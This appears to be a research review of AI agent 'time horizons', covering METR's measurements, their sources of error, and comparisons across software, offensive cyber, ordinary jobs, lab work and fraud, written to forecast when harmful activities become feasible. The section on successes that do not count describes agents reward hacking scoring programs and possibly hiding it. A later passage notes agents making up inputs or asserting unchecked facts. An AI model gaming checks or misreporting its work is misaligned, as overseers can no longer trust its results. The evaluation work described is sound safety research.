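METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real tasks from its own employees. These results are consistent, but they do not show how fast agents' judgement is improving. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised by the results, said that much more work is needed.

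Of the harmful activities described earlier, intrusion gives the quickest and clearest feedback. A time horizon of one working week on software tasks is therefore better evidence of what an AI can do in intrusion than in fraud or laboratory work, even if all three take an expert the same number of hours.

### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and these times are least well measured for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks lack a valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Measuring long tasks is expensive because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and some attempts will fail.

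ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up on a task would have needed longer than the time already spent. Assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another had the largest effect. It could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

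The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

Errors in the stated times that grow with task length would change the slope. Suppose the true time is proportional to the stated time raised to the power k. A doubling time of D months then becomes D/k, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is really 3.3 months if k is 1.1 and 4.0 months if k is 0.9. If the stated times are correct for one-hour tasks, a task with a stated time of 40 hours really takes 58 hours in the first case and 28 hours in the second.

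ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind and asks METR for the data to test it. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, they would finish faster than a typical expert, so the horizons of the newest models would be too low and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. Experts could also misjudge the length of tasks that nobody has timed, which might bias the trend in either direction. Neither error is likely to turn a doubling time of a few months into one of several years, because k would have to be far from one.

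### Too few tasks that agents fail

Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. A task set is saturated when the model succeeds at nearly all of it. The few remaining failures then determine where the success-rate curve falls to 50%, so one failure more or fewer changes the estimate a lot.

This happened with Opus 4.6. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so little was left to show where its abilities ended. METR's David Rein warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. On that trend, a model released about five months before Opus 4.6 would have a horizon at the bottom of the range, and one released ten or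 eleven months after it would have a horizon at the top.

METR had expected the problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were necessary. Version 1.1 had already doubled the number of long tasks, and METR reports that this lowered the top of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. For Opus 4.6, it was back up to 5.5 times.

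The margins of error exaggerate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. They describe how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR gives all its models largely the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, the horizons of all the strong models rise together. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone, at least while neither is near the ceiling.

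### Successes that do not count

Agents sometimes get credit for a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR changes any scores. METR's description of the method doesn't include how many runs it has re-scored, so readers can't tell how much these corrections affect a given model's results.

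If one in ten of GPT-5's successes around its 50% horizon were a cheat that reviewers missed, the true success rate there would be 45% and the horizon would be 22% shorter, as in the worked example. Missed cheating would have much effect on the doubling time only if it became steadily more common from one model to the next. That is possible, since a more capable agent may be better at finding flaws in a marking program and hiding what it did. Faulty tasks can also make the measured horizon too short, when a marking program rejects good work.

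The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. When METR introduced the new tasks, it also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3 had 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. The differences were statistically significant only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both scored higher with Vivaria. On the new tasks, METR ran three models, including those two, through both systems, and each scored about the same with both. These differences are small compared with the other errors, but they show that a horizon depends on both the model and its scaffold.

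### When an hour is not always an hour

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that all the AIs share:

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and its shape is estimated from the data. A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take people the same time may not be equally hard for an AI. Both versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all twelve measures. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for it comes from pooling all 26.

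The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's margins of error. All the methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so the flat stretch does not account for the recent long horizons.

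If models passed through the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, their horizons could have grown quickly without much improvement in ability, and the apparent acceleration would be partly an artefact. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability directly, without converting it to hours. After they adjusted the scale, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own revised horizons did. METR's straight line uses an AI's results on every task, so a local irregularity has little effect on it. METR has therefore been plotting something close to a measure of ability, expressed in hours that are somewhat inaccurate at the short end. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

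The same reasoning makes extrapolation riskier. The tasks that Fithian and Nguyen analysed go up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same trend. If tasks between one week and one month are about equally hard for AIs, an agent that can do week-long tasks could soon do month-long ones. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon would stall even while ability kept improving at the same rate.

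### What the errors mean for dates

An error in the horizon has a fairly small effect on estimates of when a harmful activity becomes feasible. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The same error would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether a particular model can do a particular job today.

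The growth rate is the more reliable number, but it depends on which years and tasks are included. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by more than half. If an activity takes an expert a month, or about 160 hours, and the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours, that horizon must double twice before they have a 50% chance of success. That would take about seven months at the November pace and about thirteen at the average pace since 2019.

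The recent pace may not last. In early 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that spending so quickly. There was still no sign of this slowdown in November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

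## Comparing task lengths across domains

The best agents' time horizon of about a working week applies to software. Anyone who uses it to predict when AI could manage an intrusion, a laboratory protocol or a fraud assumes that horizons in different kinds of work move together. If the ability to finish long tasks were a single general limit, a model would have the same horizon in every domain, or at least horizons in a fixed ratio. A model released at time t would have a horizon in domain d of

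h_d(t) = c_d × H(t)

Here H(t) is the general ability, which grows from one generation of models to the next, and c_d is a constant for each domain. On a logarithmic scale, the domains would form parallel lines with the same doubling time. If instead two domains started with equal task lengths that doubled every 4.2 months in one and every 8 months in the other, the lengths would differ by more than a factor of six after two years.

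### METR's comparison in 2025

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other kinds of work. It reported that horizons in different domains follow similar exponential trends at different absolute levels, and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cites the comparison as a sign that horizons are lengthening in mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use as well as software.

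These measurements predate the models of 2026, so the levels are out of date, but the reasons for the differences still matter. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks. People scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. The tasks are so short that length can hardly explain the AI systems' failures. The systems more likely lacked a skill, such as reading a screen accurately.

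In some domains, the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of success. Fithian and Nguyen recount that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks and doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. If the success rate does not fall as tasks get longer, there is no particular length at which it drops to 50%, so h_d has no clear value.

### AISI's measurements of cyber tasks

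Cybersecurity has the most detailed estimates outside general software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

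In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The starting date probably explains part of the change. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the 8-month figure as an upper bound, traces horizons from early 2023, when models managed tasks of under ten minutes half the time, to mid-2025, when they managed more than an hour. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

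Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not determine by how much. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. With the suite saturated, these results fit a horizon a little above 12 hours about as well as one many times longer. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks.

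The token limit kept the suite usable for longer, because without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. A model that wastes fewer tokens per step can complete a longer task under the limit, so the horizon measures token efficiency as well as skill. In AISI's cyber ranges, models may use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the suite's limit, and would probably do still better with more. Recent models gain the most from higher limits, which suggests that a fixed limit understates how fast the horizon is growing.

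AISI still uses these tasks to compare models below the frontier. In July 2026, it ran 70 of them with the same limit and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. AISI now tests the strongest models on harder cyber ranges, such as the one in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), where the result is a count of completed attacks and cannot be converted into hours.

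### Independent studies of offensive security

The first independent estimate came from a single researcher, Peters (2025), whose *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The doubling time was about 5 months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledges that each model had only one attempt at each task.

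That work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters's comment on the grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus repeated the study on 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, using ten security professionals to calibrate the times. According to the main results quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 3.2 hours, both above the trend.

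The two studies found similar doubling times but very different horizons. Extrapolating back eight months from a 3.1-hour horizon, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, gives about 70 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, more than ten times what Peters had measured. AISI's figure of more than an hour for the same period supports the later study. Changing the tasks, timings and procedure can evidently shift the measured horizon tenfold while hardly affecting the doubling time.

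The token budget also has a large effect on measured task length. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace, with no change to the model. Many of its failures on long tasks at the smaller budget therefore came from running out of tokens.

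### Ordinary jobs

In a much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered most of the American job market. They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, kept those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, and had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples. Each of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered a share of the examples in at most 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the replies from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the reply without edits.

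The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks, with a median length of 2¾ hours. Managers would have accepted 60% of the replies, and task length made little difference. From that average, a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way and found a slope four times as steep, which would lower success from 60% to 34% for the same tenfold increase.

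They tested several explanations for the gap. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mixing strong and weak models together does not explain it either, since nearly all the curves for individual models are also flat. They think the kind of work is a more likely cause, because METR's tasks have relatively definite answers, while ordinary jobs involve a wider mix of knowledge and skills.

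The format of the test may matter at least as much. Every example had to contain all the information needed to solve it, and the model replied once, in text, without opening files or talking to anyone. A job that takes an expert five days in this study involves little text and few dependent steps for the AI, so the model has almost no opportunity to build on an early mistake.

Mertens and colleagues offer a formula that fits this reading. Suppose a task of length T contains N = N₀ × T^γ dependent steps, all of which must go right. The slope of the success curve is then −γ/σ, where σ measures how much the number of steps a model can sustain varies from task to task. If the number of steps grows in proportion to time in METR's tasks (γ = 1) and σ is the same in both studies, then γ is about a quarter for the job tasks, and a job ten times as long would contain only about 1.8 times as many dependent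 steps. However, γ and σ cannot be estimated separately from the data, so other explanations are possible.

The slope also differs between types of work, as a few of the 22 groups of occupations show.

| Occupations | Accepted without edits | Average length in hours | Slope (change in log-odds per tenfold length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
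| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | −0.24 |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 | −0.18 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 |

Success rates clearly fell with task length in about half of the groups. The others, including the last two in the table, had no detectable slope. Legal work had the lowest success rate and no visible relation to length, as we would expect if knowledge were the limit. But the legal sample had only 600 ratings, too few to rule out a slope as steep as the one for computer work.

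Newer models had higher success rates than older ones, by about the same amount on short and long tasks. But models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in combining subtasks, which greater size alone does not provide.

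### Why a flat curve gives odd horizons

Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of job task that leading models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates for software. They prefer not to rely on this figure because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success greatly increases the task length at which models reach a given rate. With their average slope, the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time would be roughly 100,000 times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. For software, METR found a ratio of four to six.

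Revisions have large effects on the horizon for the same reason. In the preliminary April version, which Clark quotes, the leading models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of three to four hours. The July version gives success rates of about 57% on a median task and 44% on a five-day one, which puts the horizon near 20 hours. A change of about six percentage points in the success rate is enough to produce that difference.

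Measuring how fast the odds of success rise on a task of fixed length removes the effect of the slope from the comparison. The yearly gain in log-odds is the slope per tenfold increase in task length, times 0.301 (the logarithm of two), times the number of doublings in a year. For job tasks that is 0.27 × 0.301 × 12/2.7, or 0.36, so the odds of success multiply by 1.4 each year. For software, with METR's slope of 1.08 and a doubling time of 4.2 months, the gain is 0.93, and the odds multiply by 2.5. AI is therefore improving faster at software by this measure, even though its doubling time is shorter for job tasks.

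### One horizon or many

| Kind of work | Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AISI, from METR's data | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Offensive security | Peters | 50% | five years to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Offensive security | Lyptus, in Clark | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
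| Text-based job tasks | Mertens and colleagues | any | mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 2.7 months |

The first four rows are close enough to suggest that a common factor drives progress in software and cyber work. But METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, both kinds of work happen on a computer, and in both a program can often check the result. The agreement between them is therefore weak evidence about domains that have none of these features.

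Similar trends across domains could also come from a common driver rather than a common limit. Developers spend more on computing power and training every year, which could improve several separate abilities at similar rates without any one of them holding the others back. A better test is whether a model that beats the trend in one domain also beats it in others. Opus 4.6 beat the trend on both METR's software tasks and Lyptus's security tasks. The evidence from Mythos Preview is less clear. It far exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks, but adding it to METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Either it improved especially at cyber work, or METR's tasks were too short to measure its full gain, since METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours.

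Time horizons in cyber and software are not far apart. On software tasks, METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was between 122 and 164 minutes, depending on the scaffold. Based on the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, its 80% horizon would be 20 to 41 minutes, compared with AISI's 16 minutes in cyber. Even the larger gap equals only about six months of progress, and the difference in token budgets could explain some of it. Horizons for computer use were much shorter, and the measure is barely meaningful for ordinary jobs and video.

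A single general limit on task length fits software and intrusion reasonably well. In other domains, skill, tools or the form of the task matter so much that the horizon in one domain cannot be used to estimate the horizon in another. A forecaster can estimate when AI will be able to carry out an intrusion by starting from the software trend and allowing a margin of a few months, but these comparisons do not justify doing the same for other hazards.

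### Laboratory work and fraud

Laboratory work and fraud have few estimates of this kind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models beat scientists with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at advising on experiments that had gone wrong. But these tests measure knowledge, and they give little evidence of whether a model could complete weeks of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. In a longer genetic design task, models could find the components they needed but failed to assemble them in the right order. This resembles a failure caused by task length, though AISI does not express the result in hours.

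The science and sales rows in the study by Mertens and colleagues are the nearest available figures, but they cover only work that fits in a single written reply. A sales message is a small part of a deception that lasts for months. For physical work, Fithian and Nguyen warn that human time may not be the best way to rank tasks by difficulty. Much of a laboratory protocol's length, for example, is waiting, which is no harder for an AI than for a person. Fraud is hard to time because researchers cannot easily hire professional fraudsters for timed tests.

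Applying the software horizon to these activities means assuming that c_d is the same for both. If the true horizon is ten times shorter, then at the recent pace the forecast will be about a year too early.

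## Experiments that vary length and knowledge separately

Horizons differ between kinds of work, but comparing domains cannot explain why. Desktop work and programming require different skills and different numbers of steps, so an AI that does worse at one may lack a skill or may make a mistake along the way. An experiment can vary either skill or length and hold the other fixed. Researchers have lengthened tasks that an AI already does well, scored the parts of a task alongside the whole, given agents hints, and removed pieces of their scaffolds.

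### Lengthening an easy task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required almost no knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the word sequence supplied the plan, so the model only had to repeat one simple step.

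Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies about 95% reliability per step. Larger models went more turns without an error than smaller ones from the same family, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required. A new model's ability to complete longer tasks is therefore not evidence that it knows more.

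Accuracy on each turn also fell as a run went on. To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the record, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. With errors, accuracy fell even in the largest models. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, which violates the chain model's assumption that steps fail independently. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

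In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave stronger models many words in a single turn and measured how many each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied step reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
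| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their step reliabilities differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

The difficulty of this task comes almost entirely from its length, and an agent that can run code could avoid it by adding the numbers with a one-line program. Real tasks also offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan, so Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

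### Lengthening realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that models could already do. Their benchmark, HORIZON, either adds required steps to a task or joins several separate tasks into one. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a first run. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet then attempted the longer versions, for a total of more than 3,100 runs.

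Success rates held steady or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. Success fell most steeply on the robot arm tasks. As these tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%. If each extension had only added another task as hard as the first, GPT-5-mini's rates on the longer tasks would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%.

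Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The model had to write its whole plan for the robot arms in advance, and the simulator carried it out without showing the model what happened, so the model could not use the third movement to correct an error in the second. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points around GPT-5-mini's 26%.

Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven causes, after checking its labels against a human annotator's on 40 runs. Three causes are rare in short tasks: overlooking an earlier instruction, building on an earlier mistake, and losing information that no longer fits in the agent's memory. The other four occur at any length: misjudging the state of the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, making a false assumption, and planning badly. Planning errors and memory failures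 became the main causes of failure as tasks grew longer, and the researchers conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix this.

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models did last longer, but the researchers had given them the plan. Planning doesn't fit neatly under either length or knowledge. An agent that can do every step but can't put the steps in a workable order lacks a skill, but a short task would never reveal this. Both HORIZON models date from 2025, and the length of software tasks that models can complete has grown rapidly since then, which suggests that newer models would last longer.

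*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of desktop work. It joined tasks from OSWorld, the set of simple computer-use tasks described earlier, into 347 chains of two to four. A program chose tasks that would not destroy what the next one needed, and the original automatic checks decided whether each task had succeeded. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.5 had 75 steps per task. The best result was 31% of chains completed.

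If the tasks are independent and each chain has about three, a 31% success rate on whole chains corresponds to roughly 68% on each task. Siu and colleagues have no single-task scores for exactly the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from chaining them. Three of the four models did better when they saw one task at a time instead of the full list, but they then tended to leave progress scattered or do little on the later tasks.

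A person typically finishes a chain of four tasks in less than eight minutes, so the time people need explains these failures no better than it explained the earlier ones on single OSWorld tasks.

### Scores for the parts and for the whole

Researchers can also score the parts of a task separately without changing the task. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), agents do administrative work for healthcare providers on a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of the sub-tasks but completed 51.9% of the whole tasks. A version that worked from screenshots passed 78.4% of the sub-tasks and completed 36.3% of the whole tasks.

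The scores resemble the pattern the chain model predicts but do not quite fit it. If failures fell on sub-tasks at random, the first pair of scores would imply about six sub-tasks per task, and the screenshot version would have completed 23% of the tasks. It completed 36%, so its failures were probably concentrated in certain tasks, as they would be if those tasks required something the agent could not do. The calculation is rough because tasks differ in their number of sub-tasks, but it suggests that a lack of knowledge or skill limited the agent, as well as task length.

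*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) shows both limits more clearly. Every agent had difficulty with two stages of the analysis, even when attempting them alone. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the statistical comparison as a separate task, but no agent passed it in the full pipeline, where it depends on the output of every other stage. Pass rates also fell within the pipeline for two other stages that agents largely passed alone. Expert help with only the statistics would therefore do little for such an agent, and expert help with the two difficult stages would remove the knowledge limit but not the length limit.

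A robotics experiment shows one way joining tasks causes failure. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Its success rates on the two separate movements multiply to 89%, but it completed the pair only 71% of the time. It got through the door in 85% of attempts and reached the object in 83% of those. The direction it faced after the door varied, and sometimes the object was out of view. The paper suggests teaching the robot to turn and search, which is a modest skill to add.

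Tests of the separate parts of a task usually start each part from a clean state, but in a real chain each part starts from whatever state the previous one left. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews the same pattern in language-model agents, which may satisfy most of the constraints on a travel plan and still produce a plan that fails.

For this reason, estimates of dangerous abilities that combine sub-task scores, like the earlier estimate of whether an AI could copy itself to other machines, may be too high. They can also be too low, because multiplying average scores understates the success rate when failures bunch together, as in the healthcare tasks. Without a measurement of the whole activity, it is hard to know which error is larger.

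### Guided and unguided runs

If an agent fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, giving it that piece should let it finish. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team on each task had taken between two minutes and almost 25 hours. In unguided runs, the agent received only the task. In guided runs, it received a series of questions that led towards the solution, and only its answer to the last one counted.

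| Model | Tasks solved without guidance | Tasks solved with guidance | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Guidance raised the average share of tasks completed across all eight models from 9.7% to 10.9%, or about half a task out of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview answered nearly half the questions but rarely finished a task. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the solution even when told which method to use.

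The comparison is imperfect because unguided runs had 15 steps in total, while guided runs had five per question. A guided task with five questions therefore allowed more steps overall but only five for the final, decisive question. Still, splitting tasks into short pieces should have helped agents whose main problem was length, and it hardly did. The 2024 models were mostly limited by knowledge on these tasks.

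By 2026, hints made more difference. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on two sets of simulated attacks, one against web applications and one that starts from a foothold inside a network. Each task comes with three levels of information. For web applications, the agent gets the address of the application, then the pages that contain weaknesses, then the kind of weakness on each. Inside a network, it gets an entry point, then a map, then specific weaknesses and hints. More concrete hints raised the success rate of the best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside networks.

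The two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the O-ring model predicts this change if agents have become more reliable at the other steps. A human expert who points an agent towards the right target may therefore add more to its chance of success now than in 2024. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed at two thirds of the web tasks, so finding the weakness was only part of the difficulty.

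### Hints also shorten the task

A hint gives an agent knowledge and can also shorten its task, so the gain from a hint doesn't measure missing knowledge alone. An agent that knows which page has a weakness can skip the search for it, and the search may take up most of the steps.

METR's curve gives a sense of how large this problem is. For GPT-5 on software tasks, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.57 with each doubling of the time an expert needs. The hints on the web tasks multiplied the odds of success by 2.6, a gain of 0.94 in log-odds, or 1.65 doublings. At that slope, a hint that taught the agent nothing and only cut the expert's time to about a third would have produced the entire gain. Inside networks, where the odds rose 1.9-fold, cutting the time to about half would have been enough. These figures are rough because the slope comes from another model and another kind of task,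 but they show that Liu and colleagues' results fit a length limit as well as a knowledge limit.

Timing human experts on the same tasks with and without hints would help separate the effects of length and knowledge. Suppose a hint cuts an expert's time from six hours to two. The success curve for unhinted tasks predicts how much an agent should gain from the shorter length alone, and any gain beyond that probably comes from the knowledge in the hint. Cybench doesn't allow this comparison, because its human teams competed without the guiding questions.

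A larger token budget can also increase what an agent knows. When agents with larger budgets get further on cyber ranges, some of the improvement may come from discovering, by trial and error, information that a hint would have provided.

### The same model in a different scaffold

Changing the scaffold doesn't change what the model knows, so it should show how much of a failure comes from losing track of the work. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the horizon gap to the scaffold, but say that none of the papers they surveyed contains the controlled comparison needed to determine how much the scaffold and the model each contribute. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also attribute an agent's performance to the model and scaffold working together.

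Smaller experiments do hold the model fixed. In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more interactive terminal and counted the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guided score rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. The hardest task it solved had taken the fastest human team 2 hours 3 minutes, compared with 52 minutes before the change. GPT-4o's unguided score fell from 17.5% to 10% with the same terminal. The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another, so tests with a single scaffold may rank models wrongly.

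*AblateCell* (2026) comes close to the two-way test. It describes an agent that reproduces published computer models of cells and then removes parts of them to see which ones matter. The complete agent succeeded on 88.9% of tasks. Without the division between planner and executor, which keeps the work organised, it succeeded on 65.4%, and its running costs rose by 55% as it repeated failed attempts. Without the tool that looks up domain knowledge, it succeeded on 70.2%. Removing support for length therefore lowered the success rate about as much as removing support for knowledge.

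Removing both at once would show how they interact. If the two losses were independent, success would fall to about 52%. A much higher figure would mean that each can partly substitute for the other. The agent without domain knowledge wasted more trials on blind exploration, which made its task longer, and this hints that the two overlap.

The balance was different in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), which used GLM-5.3-Flash throughout. Its scaffold stores hidden rules of the environment, such as side effects that the tools do not report, and separately tracks the current state of the records the agent is changing. The complete system finished 80% of tasks, compared with 75% without state tracking and 55% without the stored rules. All the scores are multiples of five points, which suggests a set of perhaps 20 tasks. In that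 case, removing state tracking lost only one task. Removing the rules would have lost five, which is harder to dismiss and suggests that tracking state does not make up for not knowing what the agent's actions do.

Failed runs also suggest what a better scaffold could fix. Wang and colleagues, who are not the team behind HORIZON, classified the original error in each of the 95 failures described earlier. In 42% of these runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, it made up an input or asserted something it had never checked. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These are judgements from reading the records, since the researchers did not rerun the agents with any of the fixes.

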